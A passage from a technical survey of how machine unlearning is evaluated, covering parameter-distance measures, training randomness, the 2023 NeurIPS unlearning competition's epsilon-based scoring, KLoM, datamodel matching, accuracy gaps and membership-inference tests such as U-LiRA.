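| EfficientNet-B0 | 15.3 | 30.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 34.1% |
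| RepVGG-A2 | 71.4 | 94.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 81.9 | 99.1% |

No unlearning method flips signs at random, so we can't use these numbers to predict how an unlearned model at the same distance would behave. But they do show that a distance of 2% is not safe in general. Fixing seeds and aligning units doesn't answer this objection, because the two models here already match in both respects.

### Training randomness

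Thudi and colleagues concede in *Unrolling SGD* that training randomness makes any single retrained model a noisy reference. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, call parameter differences unreliable for this reason.

If two retrained models are typically a distance of 30 apart in parameter space, an unlearned model at distance 30 from one of them may be as good as the other retrained model. To get much closer, the unlearning method would have to reproduce the random details of one particular training run, which unlearning does not require.

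Outputs also vary between retrained models. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) restates the known result that models with similar loss can make conflicting predictions about the same case, so two retrained models may well disagree about a difficult photograph. Comparing outputs ignores parameter differences that do not affect behaviour, but measuring the remaining variation still requires several retrained models.

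In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested how much fixing the seeds would help an evaluator. They trained 32 small GPT-2 language models with 124 million weights each, using eight seeds and four conditions. Within a seed, all four models were identical to the last bit until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, three of them received a different text in one of the 256 rows of the batch. After that, training was deterministic and all four models used the same data.

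At the end of training, the weights of a model that had received the changed row were an average distance of 235 from those of its unchanged twin. Two unchanged models with different seeds were 533 apart. Changing one row in one batch had thus moved the weights 44% as far as changing the seed did. The researchers compared this with the *loss barrier*, the amount by which the loss rises when the weights of two models are mixed in varying proportions. A high barrier suggests that training has led to separate solutions. The barrier between a changed model and its twin was only 3% of the barrier between seeds. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the peak loss between seeds is already well up the range of losses such a model can have, whereas distance has no similar upper limit.

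The way the distance changed over time is an even bigger problem for verification error. Each changed row contained a short passage: a text about a real person, a text about an invented one, or random characters. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two prose passages predicted it measurably better than models that had seen the other. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage, but the distance had grown. For the passage about the invented person, it rose from 1.4 after fifty steps to 237 at the end. It also hardly depended on the content, since random characters moved the weights about as far as prose.

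Fixed seeds keep hidden units in place. The activations of a changed model and its twin pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.96, while the median for models with different seeds was close to zero. Aligning the units would therefore shrink the distance between seeds and raise the 44%. However, fixed seeds cannot stop a tiny change in the data from growing into a large change in the weights. An unlearning method would have to reproduce that change in the weights to reach a verification error of zero, even though it carries no visible trace of the text that caused it. The experiment covered only one small model and one point of insertion, and the two measures of function might have missed some difference in behaviour.

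### The missing scale, and what distance is still good for

An evaluator can report the distance between two retrained models' parameters as well as the original model's distance from a retrained one. If the original is no farther from a retrained model than two retrained models are from each other, as may have been the case for the celebrity classifiers of Andreou and colleagues, the measure cannot detect the effect of the forget set. Even with both distances for reference, the result doesn't show how the model treats a person's photograph. A difference in outputs can be expressed in a natural unit, such as percentage points of confidence.

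*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) argues that parameter distance remains a valuable measure because many earlier studies use it and because theories of unlearning describe how an algorithm moves away from the old solution. Wide use is weak evidence that a measure is good, but the second reason is stronger. An unlearning algorithm acts on weights, so proofs about its steps naturally produce bounds on weights. Certified removal starts from such a bound and adds noise, which turns the bound into a statement about distributions.

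### Distributions over millions of weights

Comparing distributions answers the objections about randomness and, in most cases, about reordering. If training treats all hidden units alike, every order of the units is equally likely among retrained models. The same is true of unlearned models if the unlearning method also treats the units alike.

It is hard to tell whether two such distributions are close. A network with 11 million weights is a point in a space of 11 million dimensions, where even a Gaussian distribution has about 60 trillion variances and covariances to estimate. Training a classifier to tell unlearned models from retrained ones has a related problem. With 512 of each in so many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if both come from the same distribution. Checking whether the boundary reflects a real difference requires models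 that were not used to find it.

Triantafillou and colleagues, who organised the 2023 competition, gave up on testing weights for this reason. They fed a sample from the forget set to 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models and compared the margins, so that each model contributed a single number. They also worked sample by sample because two unlearning methods can have similar overall values of ε and still treat particular samples very differently.

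### Equal weight distributions imply equal output distributions

The switch to outputs is legitimate in one direction. Choose any inputs x₁, …, x_m and any set T of possible answers to them. Let B be the set of all weights that produce answers in T:

B = { w : (M_w(x₁), …, M_w(x_m)) ∈ T }

The answers fall in T exactly when the weights fall in B. If unlearned and retrained weights have the same distribution, then

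Pr[unlearned answers ∈ T] = Pr[w_u ∈ B] = Pr[w_r ∈ B] = Pr[retrained answers ∈ T]

and the output distributions are equal too. The same substitution carries an (ε, δ) bound from weights to outputs. So if a test on outputs separates the two kinds of model, their weights must differ in distribution as well.

*Risk-Aware Output Control* overlooks this when it says that even certified indistinguishability from retraining guarantees nothing about output behaviour. A small Euclidean distance between parameters guarantees nothing about outputs, but nearly equal distributions of parameters do. In the example with the input (100, 99), adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to both weights of both classifiers largely hides the shift of 0.02. The first classifier then answers "yes" 51% of the time and the second 49%, so their outputs are nearly indistinguishable, although the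 noise also makes them useless for this input. The paper's other evidence is an image on which a certified method and retraining relied on visibly different regions. One pair of models cannot refute a claim about distributions, since two retrained models might differ in the same way.

The converse is false, as the earlier example of sorted hidden units shows. If retraining puts the small network's two units in either order equally often, an examiner who sees the weights will recognise half of the retrained models, so the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning is not met for any ε unless δ is at least one half.

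Whether this failure matters depends on who can see the weights. If the method chose the order according to whether the woman's photograph was in the forget set, anyone who downloaded the model could learn this from the order, but nobody could learn it by querying the model. *WARP* mentions attacks that reconstruct forgotten data from the difference between two sets of parameters. A bound on weights therefore protects more than a bound on outputs if the company publishes the full model, though the extra protection is worth less if the model is behind an interface.

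An evaluator also never sees all of a model's outputs. *Loss is Not Behavior* states that imitating a model's outputs on a limited evaluation set is not enough to certify unlearning. A bound on weight distributions covers every input, including those no one thought to test.

Against this, Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, object that nobody can check a definition over weights from the released predictor alone, because doing so requires checkpoints or other records of training. They restate the definition in terms of outputs, for inputs X drawn from a mixture of the retain set and the forget set:

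D( law of f_r(X), law of f_u(X) ) ≤ ε

Here f_r and f_u are the retrained and unlearned predictors, and D measures the difference between two distributions. Read literally, the formula pools the outputs for all inputs. Suppose one model classifies photograph A as young and photograph B as old, and another model does the opposite. Both output "young" half of the time, so the pooled distributions are equal even though the models' outputs differ for each photograph. Comparing the outputs input by input, as the competition did, avoids this problem.

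*Risk-Aware Output Control* would go further and stop using a retrained model for comparison. It proposes that outputs should be acceptable with probability at least 1 − α on retained data and unacceptable with probability at least β on data to be forgotten, where the developer defines what counts as acceptable. This aim differs from removing the influence of samples, because a retrained model that never saw the woman's photograph could fail such a test by estimating her age correctly from other people's faces. The paper acknowledges the objection that a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy data protection law, which concerns how an organisation processes data. It replies that there are other reasons for unlearning and that work on parameters should continue alongside work on outputs.

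### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic problem in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Suppose the age model's training set contains the same photograph twice, once from the woman and once from a relative who has not asked for deletion. A training step on one copy changes the weights exactly as a step on the other would, so the same final weights could result from training that used her copy or training that used only the relative's.

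Some definitions count a model as unlearned if training without the sample could have produced its weights. By that standard the original model already qualifies, so the company can leave it untouched and claim compliance. Thudi and colleagues argue that the problem extends to samples that are not identical, and that the same weights can count as both unlearned and not unlearned. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for the algorithm that produced a model, and that no property of the finished weights can prove that unlearning took place.

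This argument gives no reason to prefer outputs to parameters. Identical weights produce identical outputs on every input, so if we cannot tell from the weights whether training used the woman's copy, we cannot tell from the outputs either. *Risk-Aware Output Control* nevertheless cites the problem as one reason to move to guarantees about outputs. Its proposal avoids the problem only by no longer asking which data the model was trained on.

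A definition over distributions offers a better reply, because it depends on how often training produces certain weights, not merely on whether it can. Suppose a crude training procedure picks one sample at random and sets the model's only weight to that value. With the samples 2, 9 and 9, the weight is 9 with probability 2/3. After one 9 is removed, this probability is 1/2. Leaving the model unchanged then achieves (ε, 0)-unlearning with ε = 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 1.5, since the probability of a 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2). Doing nothing is therefore fairly close to retraining here, as one would expect when a duplicate remains, but it is not perfect unlearning under this definition.

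Thudi and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that someone who is free to choose how often training draws each sample could make the distributions match too. The usual definition does not allow that freedom, because it fixes the training algorithm in advance. Verification is still a problem, because an outsider who receives one finished model cannot tell which algorithm the company ran. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but they want someone to check that the company used the certified algorithm, which requires evidence about the training process as well as the model.

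Later papers examine how close such matches can be. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes the apparent contradiction of a model that was both trained and not trained on the same examples. According to *The Measure of Deception* (2025), one can often find other data that lead to a similar model, but work that assumed fixed-point arithmetic showed exact matches to be unrealistic. The difficulty of matching exactly weakens the strictest form of the argument. Weights that agree only within a tolerance may still produce different outputs, as the classifier that moved by 0.02 did. However, an approximate match may be enough to cause doubt for a verifier who has to allow for rounding error.

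### The order of training stages

The discussion so far has treated the retrained model as a well-defined target, at least as a distribution. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a large class of methods can reach that target when models are trained in stages, as language models are. The paper defines the target by outputs. An unlearned model is retrain-equivalent if its predictions on a set of test inputs differ from the retrained model's by an average squared difference of at most some tolerance τ.

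Their theorem concerns *local* methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. It covers linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. One model trains on dataset A and then on dataset B, and another trains on B and then on A. In each stage, a penalty keeps the weights near those from the stage before, so the two models end up with different weights. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent, which means taking steps that increase the loss on it. If Δ₀ is the initial difference between their weights, the difference after t steps is

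Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) · XᵀX)^t · Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, k is the number of samples in the forget set and X is the matrix of their inputs. Any part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set grows exponentially. With a single weight, a single forget-set input of 1 and η = 0.1, the difference is multiplied by 1.2 at every step. Two models that start 0.1 apart are 0.62 apart after ten steps and 3.8 apart after twenty.

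Yu and colleagues prove that the difference in predictions on a generic test set also grows exponentially once the number of steps is large enough. When the average squared difference between the two models' predictions exceeds 4τ, the models cannot both be within τ of the same retrained model. Giving each model its own reference, retrained with the stages in that model's order, would only delay the failure, because the distance between the two references is fixed. A more serious limitation is that gradient ascent in this setting eventually drives even a single model away from any fixed target. The theorem is therefore most informative about long runs, which developers avoid because they ruin the model.

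Yu and colleagues' experiments used short unlearning runs. They fine-tuned each of five Llama and Qwen language models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages: following instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematical reasoning, and refusing unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other stages in the same order. Then they unlearned the refusal data for one epoch with gradient ascent or one of two related local methods. The resulting loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by over 20% depending on the order of the stages. In nearly every case, unlearning was slowest when the refusal stage had come last.

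Training order also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. In a separate test, the authors trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights to give an unsafe answer in two phrasings, then unlearned one of them. Only the unlearned phrasing became less likely after four of the six training orders, while both became less likely after the other two.

These experiments show that the same unlearning method leads to different behaviour when applied to models trained on the same data in different orders. None of them includes a retrained model, so they do not show which order comes closest to that standard, or how far any of them is from it. For two of the Llama models, some pairs of fine-tuned versions made nearly the same predictions on both the forgotten and the retained prompts before unlearning, but diverged afterwards. Their weights must have differed in a way that those predictions did not reveal,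 which is a reason to look at more than outputs.

Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method for models trained in stages can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, working without knowledge of the training history, and reaching retrain equivalence. Their result does not cover certified methods, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, or methods that use the retain set. Methods that use the retain set are the obvious alternative, but they typically need more retained data as the training data becomes more varied, which makes them harder to apply to large models.

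## Experiments that compare outputs with many retrained models

To find out how far unlearned models are from the retrained standard, an evaluator has to retrain, and because of training randomness the most direct experiment uses hundreds of retrained models. For the woman who wants her photograph removed from the age model, it has four steps:

1. Train N models on the retain set, each with its own random seed.
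2. Train N original models on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each.
3. Show her photograph to all 2N models and record each model's margin for her correct age group.
4. Compare the N margins of the unlearned models with the N margins of the retrained ones.

Suppose the retrained models have margins around 1 on her photograph. If the unlearned models have margins around 4, training on the photograph still affects their outputs. If their margins are around −3, the method has gone too far, and the unusually poor answers also reveal that she was in the forget set. The method succeeds only if the unlearned models' margins are distributed like those of the retrained models.

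### The 2023 competition

Triantafillou and colleagues ran this experiment on a large scale in the competition they organised for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, to sort face images from the CASIA-SURF dataset into ten age groups. The original model correctly classified 98.98% of the training images and 96.43% of the test images. The forget set held about 2% of the training images, and no person appeared in both the forget set and the retain set. All the forget images came from two age groups, the vast majority from the most common one.

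Entrants submitted code and never saw the images or the models. The organisers also hid the rules for telling the models apart, so that nobody could tailor a method to them. Each entry had to process 512 models within eight hours, or about 56 seconds per model, which is roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes. By the end of November 2023, 1,121 teams had made 1,923 submissions, and the organisers rescored them on a new split of the data to decide the prizes.

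The competition compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones, but all 512 unlearning runs started from the same original model. This shortcut leaves out the randomness of the original training, which the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning includes.

### Estimating ε for one photograph

The organisers compared the two sets of margins by trying to tell them apart. A simple decision rule sets a threshold t and assigns every margin above t to whichever kind of model has the higher median. This rule fails if both kinds have the same median but different spreads. For example, if 90% of the unlearned models and only 30% of the retrained ones have margins between 2 and 4, a rule with two thresholds can label everything in that range "unlearned" and everything else "retrained". The organisers found they needed both types of rule, because some unlearning methods produced much narrower distributions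 than others.

Each rule has a false positive rate FPR (unlearned models taken for retrained ones) and a false negative rate FNR (the reverse). Solving the two inequalities that (ε, δ)-unlearning imposes on these rates for ε gives the estimate

ε = max{ log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) }

Suppose δ = 0, the false positive rate is 0.05 and the false negative rate is 0.40. The two terms are then log(0.95/0.40) = 0.87 and log(0.60/0.05) = 2.48, and ε is the larger one, 2.48. The rule labels 60% of the retrained models "retrained" but only 5% of the unlearned ones, so this label is 12 times as likely for a retrained model, and log 12 is 2.48.

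The evaluation repeats this for many thresholds and keeps the largest ε. If both of a rule's error rates are zero, ε is infinite. If only one is zero, the evaluation discards the rule, on the assumption that more models would have revealed a few mistakes.

### From ε to a score

The competition then turned each photograph's ε into points. It divided the values of ε into bins of width 0.5 and halved the points from each bin to the next. A photograph with ε below 0.5 earns 1 point, one with ε between 0.5 and 1 earns half a point, and the example with ε = 2.48 earns a sixteenth. (The published formula, read literally, numbers the bins from 0 and doubles all of these values, which doesn't affect any ranking.) The average over the forget set is the forgetting quality F, and the final score also takes accuracy into account:

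score = F × (retain accuracy, unlearned / retrained) × (test accuracy, unlearned / retrained)

If unlearning lowers retain accuracy from 99% to 94% and test accuracy from 96% to 91%, the method keeps 90% of its F. Moving every photograph up one bin halves F. The score therefore puts far more weight on forgetting than on moderate losses of accuracy.

Averaging also makes F more lenient than the formal definition. A method has an F of 0.5 if it leaves every photograph at ε = 0.7, but also if it leaves half of them at 0.3 and makes the other half perfectly recognisable as unlearned. The organisers considered using the worst ε in the forget set instead, but many methods had similar worst cases, which made the methods hard to rank.

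### Results and stability of the rankings

After the competition, Triantafillou and colleagues reran seven of the top eight entries, leaving out one they could not reproduce. They compared these with plain fine-tuning on the retain set and with five published methods. Several entries beat all the published methods on both F and the final score.

Most of the successful entries first damaged the model and then repaired it by training on the retain set. Sebastian Oleszko's entry, which had the highest F, reset the 99% of weights with the smallest magnitude, but it also lost the most through the accuracy penalty. The winning team, fanchuan, pushed the model's outputs on forget images towards a uniform distribution, then alternated between separating forget images from retain images and training on the retain set.

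The comparison favoured the entries because their developers had spent weeks improving this score. The organisers partly compensated by tuning the published methods on the same score. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, the organisers tuned every method only lightly, and some but not all entries still beat the published methods. The organisers found no settings that worked well for fanchuan's method within the small range they tried.

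They also tested whether the rankings depended on the shortcuts. The most thorough version used 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained models for each of 20 repetitions, or 20,480 of each in total. Reusing one set of 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models across all repetitions gave similar scores and the same ranking, as did resampling from a pool of 8,192. But the competition's own shortcut of starting from a single original model underestimated fanchuan's method, which adds no explicit noise and so depends more on the model it starts from.

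Although the rankings were stable, the methods did not all fail on the same people. Some photographs had an ε near the maximum under all twelve methods, but for others ε varied from method to method. The two methods with the highest F had little overlap in which photographs had the highest ε.

### What the number of models can reveal

With N models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/N, so the largest finite estimate of ε is log(N − 1). That maximum is 6.2 for 512 models, 4.6 for 100 and 2.9 for 20. If the true ε is 8, an evaluator with 512 models will record an estimate of either about 6 or infinity.

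Using few models also makes the estimate erratic. In the worked example, a false positive rate of 0.05 corresponds to one model out of 20. If the rule had misclassified two, ε would have been 1.79 instead of 2.48, and if it had misclassified none, the evaluation would have discarded the rule. With 512 models, the same rate corresponds to about 26, and one more mistake changes ε by only 0.04.

Trying many thresholds biases ε upward, because some threshold will separate the two samples by chance. Suppose unlearning is perfect, but three of the 20 retrained models and one of the 20 unlearned ones happen to have a margin above 5. That threshold gives ε = log 3 ≈ 1.1. Triantafillou and colleagues measured this effect by choosing the thresholds on one set of 1,024 models of each kind and computing the error rates on another. As expected, F rose, but only modestly, and the ranking stayed the same.

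The main weakness of this approach is that evaluating a method takes hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as the retraining the method was supposed to avoid. The organisers concede that this defeats the purpose unless a good result on one forget set predicts good results on others. Their results on the second dataset show that this is not guaranteed.

### KLoM

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, replaced the search for a decision rule with a direct measure of the difference between the two sets of margins. Their KL divergence of margins, or KLoM, uses 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models. For each input, the evaluator limits the margins to the range from −100 to 100, sorts them into 20 bins and computes

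KLoM(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of retrained models whose margin for x falls into bin i, and qᵢ is the share of unlearned models. Zero means that the two histograms are identical. To avoid dividing by zero, the evaluator sets empty bins to 0.00001, which caps the score at about 12.

Suppose the retrained models' margins fall into two bins, half in each. If a quarter of the unlearned models' margins are in the first bin and the rest are in the second, KLoM is 0.14. If all of them are in the second, KLoM is 5.1, and nearly all of that comes from the empty first bin. KLoM therefore depends on where the bins are placed. Twenty equal bins across the permitted range would each be 10 wide, and a margin of 10 corresponds to a confidence of 99.995%. Georgiev and colleagues list the need for binning as one of the measure's disadvantages.

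KLoM and ε can also disagree. Suppose 90% of the unlearned models treat a photograph exactly as retrained models do, and the other 10% give it a far higher margin than any retrained model produces. KLoM averages over the margins of the retrained models, so these extreme margins barely affect it, and it comes to only 0.11. A threshold rule would detect them, and with 100 models of each kind it would put ε at 2.3 or more.

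KLoM also covers inputs outside the forget set, which is an important advantage. Georgiev and colleagues compute it for forget, retain and validation samples (images that neither kind of model trained on). A method that reduces the model to random guessing can pass even U-LiRA, a strong membership test, but it gets a poor KLoM score on retain and validation samples because retrained models perform well on those.

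For each of the three groups, the paper reports the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of the samples fall below. The mean can hide poor results on a few samples. If 90 photographs have a KLoM of 0.1 and ten have 11.5, the mean is 1.24, the same as if every photograph had 1.24. The 95th percentile is 11.5 in the first case and 1.24 in the second. In the first case, unlearning has failed completely for the ten people concerned, each of whom may have made a separate deletion request. The 95th percentile still doesn't show how bad the results are for the worst 5%, which is 25 samples in a forget set of 500.

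There is no agreed value at which KLoM becomes acceptable. One analysis uses 6 as the limit of reasonable unlearning, a choice its authors call arbitrary. They also score the original model, which helps by showing the KLoM without any unlearning.

### Datamodel matching

Georgiev and colleagues developed KLoM to evaluate their own unlearning method. Many other methods use gradient ascent to raise the loss on the forget set, but how far it should rise is unknown. In an online article about the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a model that should forget the Harry Potter books. A plain sentence in those books about someone making telephone calls resembles sentences in many other books, so a retrained model might predict it nearly as well as the original model did. The right loss differs from sample to sample, and samples reach it at different times during unlearning. With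 SCRUB, a well-known method that uses gradient ascent, the model's outputs on many samples came close to those of the retrained models and then moved past them as unlearning continued.

*Oracle matching* fine-tunes the original model to reproduce a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and part of the retain set. It took less than 5% of the compute of retraining, whereas partial retraining needed more than 60% to do equally well on the forget set. However, oracle matching requires a retrained model, which unlearning is meant to make unnecessary.

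*Datamodel matching* predicts those outputs instead. A datamodel is a linear formula that estimates how much each training sample contributes to the model's output on a given input. To fit these formulas, the authors trained 20,000 models on random halves of the training data and recorded how the outputs varied with the samples included. To predict a retrained model's output on an input x, they subtract the contributions of the forget set:

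predicted output(x) = original output(x) − Σ_{i∈F} βᵢ(x)

The method does this for every logit, but a single margin is a simpler example. If the original model's margin for a photograph is 4.0 and the three samples in the forget set contribute 1.2, 0.5 and −0.2, the target margin is 2.5. The developer then fine-tunes the original model towards these targets.

Counting each sample's effect on itself was enough for a random forget set. A group of similar images also required counting the images' effects on one another. An image that looks easy to remove on its own may become hard for the model once its near-duplicates are removed too.

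They tested the method on nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection. Datamodel matching came close to full retraining in KLoM and clearly beat gradient ascent, gradient descent on the retain set, and SCRUB. These older methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. The accuracies (in per cent) of the CIFAR-10 models show part of the reason:

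| Forget set | Gradient ascent | Gradient descent | SCRUB | Datamodel matching | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random images | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 88.5 |
| 100 similar images | 88.1 | 88.5 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 88.5 |
| Another 100 similar images | 88.3 | 88.5 | 81.6 | 89.9 | 88.4 |
| Two contrasting groups of 250 | 10.9 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 89.9 | 88.5 |

Each method's settings in this table were chosen to minimise KLoM on the forget set alone. In the last row, this selected a gradient-ascent model that was only guessing among the ten classes, so methods must also be scored on the other two groups. Gradient descent kept its accuracy but left the outputs on the forget set largely unchanged.

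Datamodel matching was about one percentage point more accurate than retraining. Since the goal is to match retrained models, this counts as a small deviation rather than an improvement. It may arise because the datamodels average over thousands of training runs, much as an ensemble does. The method's outputs also differed from those of retrained models on the worst-matched retain and validation samples. The authors suspect that fine-tuning undoes some of the original model's overfitting to the retain set.

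The reported compute excludes the 20,000 models, on the grounds that they are trained once and used for many deletion requests. In the experiments, 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning. TRAK, a faster way to estimate the contributions, used about a thousandth of the compute. It gave worse scores but still beat the older methods.

Datamodel matching trains a model to produce the outputs that KLoM then checks, so a good score on the forget set is partly to be expected. The validation samples are a fairer test because the fine-tuning never used them. In a linear model with an L2 penalty, matching the retrained model's outputs on all the training data also moves the weights to the retrained weights. Matching them only on the retain set brought the weights almost no closer, because nearly all of the necessary change in the weights had no effect on the retain samples' outputs.

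No such result covers deep networks. One version of the method subtracts the forget set's contributions from the original model's outputs, without any fine-tuning. Its KLoM was close to that of retraining for almost all samples, even though the original weights were unchanged and retained everything they had learned from the forget set. Georgiev and colleagues note that privacy may require deleting the original model, in which case correcting its outputs is not enough. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but a low KLoM doesn't show whether the resulting model would relearn the forget set faster than a retrained one.

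### Later work with fewer models

Other researchers have used both measures, though few have the compute to train as many models. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) used KLoM with the full 100 models of each kind to show that gradient ascent fails even when the forget set is only ten random images. It also warns against choosing the best of several runs after the evaluation. A developer who needs unlearning has no retrained models to compare the runs against, so choosing this way makes a method look better than it would be in use.

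*Data-Unlearn-Bench*, by Rinberg, Puigdemont and colleagues, provides trained models and the outputs of retrained ones, so that others can compute KLoM without retraining models themselves. This works only for the datasets and forget sets in the benchmark.

Other experiments use fewer models. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2025) computed KLoM with ten models and ten bins and reported the mean and the 95th percentile. With ten models, each makes up a tenth of the histogram, so a single unusual training run can empty a bin and raise the score sharply.

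Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, asked whether developers can skip unlearning samples that hardly influenced the model. They computed the competition's score with 20 pairs of models, using CIFAR-10 because CASIA-SURF is no longer free. Unlearning the whole forget set with fanchuan's method gave an F of 0.019, and leaving the least influential samples out of that set gave 0.020 or 0.021. They conclude that skipping these samples makes no discernible difference to the score.

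This is weak evidence that skipping samples is harmless. With 20 models of each kind, the largest finite ε is 2.9, which is worth 0.03 points on the competition's scale. If Kleiman and colleagues kept that scale, an average of 0.019 means rules separated the two kinds of model perfectly for more than a third of the samples. When scores are this close to zero, a difference would be hard to detect.

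*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) applies the approach beyond image classifiers, comparing small language models with a matched retrained reference. It redraws that reference independently for each of 45 combinations of model and random seed.

### Accuracy gaps

Most papers use the *accuracy gap*, which takes much less compute because it requires only one retrained model. It is the absolute difference between the accuracy of an unlearned model and that of a retrained model on the forget set. In the competition, accuracy on the forget images was 93.6% for models fine-tuned on the retain set and 85.6% for retrained models, a gap of 8 percentage points.

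The accuracy gap can hide opposite errors, which cancel out. Suppose the forget set contains photographs of 80 typical faces and 20 unusual ones. A retrained model gets the typical faces right, having learned from similar ones, and the unusual ones wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. An unlearned model that still remembers the 20 unusual faces but now gets 20 of the typical ones wrong also has an accuracy of 80%, so the gap is zero. Yet the two models differ on 40 of the 100 photographs, and the unlearned model has kept the 20 that it should have forgotten. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) describes how a method can match the retrained accuracy by mainly unlearning samples that the model would have got right anyway, while the memorised ones remain.

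Triantafillou and colleagues found that several methods with similar accuracy gaps had very different values of F, and they conclude that the gap is a poor proxy for (ε, δ)-unlearning. They say the gap may be sufficient for uses of unlearning that don't require this definition.

The gap is still in use. *Learning with Unlearning* (November 2026) uses it as its main measure of unlearning and also reports the KL divergence between the class probabilities of the unlearned and retrained models, computed for each input and then averaged. The evaluation framework *SUPREME* includes a similar measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two and ranges from 0 to 1. Differences on separate photographs cannot cancel out in either measure, because a divergence is never negative.

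Both of these measures compare the class probabilities of only two models, whereas KLoM compares how margins vary across many. With only two models, differences caused by training randomness can look like a failure of unlearning. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* therefore uses several retrained models as the baseline and examines how confidently they classify each removed sample.

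## Tests that try to tell removed samples from unseen ones

Retraining hundreds of models is impractical for most researchers, so many of them compare samples instead. Suppose an evaluator has the unlearned age model, the woman's photograph and a photograph of a stranger that was never in the training set. A retrained model would have been trained on neither picture, so it should have no tendency to give hers a higher margin. If the unlearned model still gives hers a noticeably higher margin, a membership test can use the difference to guess which picture was once in the training set. If unlearning worked, the test should be right only half the time.

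The simplest version of this approach needs one unlearned model, a set of removed samples and a set of unseen ones. It compares the unlearned model with a retrained one indirectly, using the unlearned model's outputs on the unseen samples as a substitute for a retrained model's outputs on the removed ones. The result therefore depends on how good the test is and on whether the unseen samples are a fair substitute for the removed ones.

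### The membership game

Hayes and colleagues describe the test as a game between a challenger and an adversary:

1. The challenger trains a model, chooses a forget set and unlearns it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pick a sample from the forget set or one that was never in the training set.
3. The adversary receives the sample and the unlearned model, and guesses which kind of sample it is. The adversary knows the training algorithm, the unlearning algorithm and the distribution of the data.

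An adversary who can tell removed samples from unseen ones no more than 50% of the time has found no trace of the forget set. This is good evidence of unlearning only if the adversary is skilled, since an unskilled one would fail even if the model retained information about the removed samples.

The simplest adversaries apply one rule to all samples, such as a threshold on confidence. Suppose a model's confidence on a typical face is 0.97 if it never saw the face and 0.99 if it unlearned it, while for an unusual face these values are 0.30 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.98 separates the two cases for the typical face but labels the unusual face "unseen" even when the model unlearned it. A threshold of 0.45 separates them for the unusual face but labels the typical face "removed" even when the model never saw it. An adversary who uses a different threshold for each face can classify both correctly.

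Such an adversary has to know how models respond to that particular face in both situations, which takes many models. *U-LiRA*, the sample-specific test that Hayes and colleagues adapted from an earlier membership test called LiRA, obtains this knowledge by simulation. For a given sample, the evaluator repeatedly trains a model with the sample, unlearns it and records the margin. The evaluator also records margins from models that never saw the sample, then fits a bell curve to each group. If the model under test has margin o, the estimated probability that it unlearned the sample is

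p = N(o; μ_u, σ_u²) / ( N(o; μ_u, σ_u²) + N(o; μ_r, σ_r²) )

where N is the height of a bell curve at o, μ_u and σ_u are the mean and standard deviation for models that unlearned the sample, and μ_r and σ_r are those for models that never saw it. With means of 4 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, a margin of 3 gives p = 0.82. The evaluator guesses "removed" whenever p exceeds one half.

### How far weaker tests overstate protection

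To try this on image classifiers, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, so each image was in the training set of about 128 models. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per model, each containing 200 images of one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these to fit the bell curves, with 128 models per image for each situation, and tested the other half.

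Researchers compared U-LiRA with the best one-rule test they could find. That test trains a small classifier on a model's outputs for half of the forget set and an equal number of unseen images, then uses it to classify the remaining images as removed or unseen. It has an advantage over U-LiRA because it learns from the model under test.

Without any unlearning, both tests were right over 78% of the time. The two strongest unlearning methods were SCRUB and one that fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing weights towards zero. After these methods, the one-rule test was right less than 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but U-LiRA beat guessing by two to three times as much. If the one-rule test scored 54%, for example, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. The two tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so a test that takes little compute may be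 good enough for choosing between methods, but not for deciding whether a method protects anyone.

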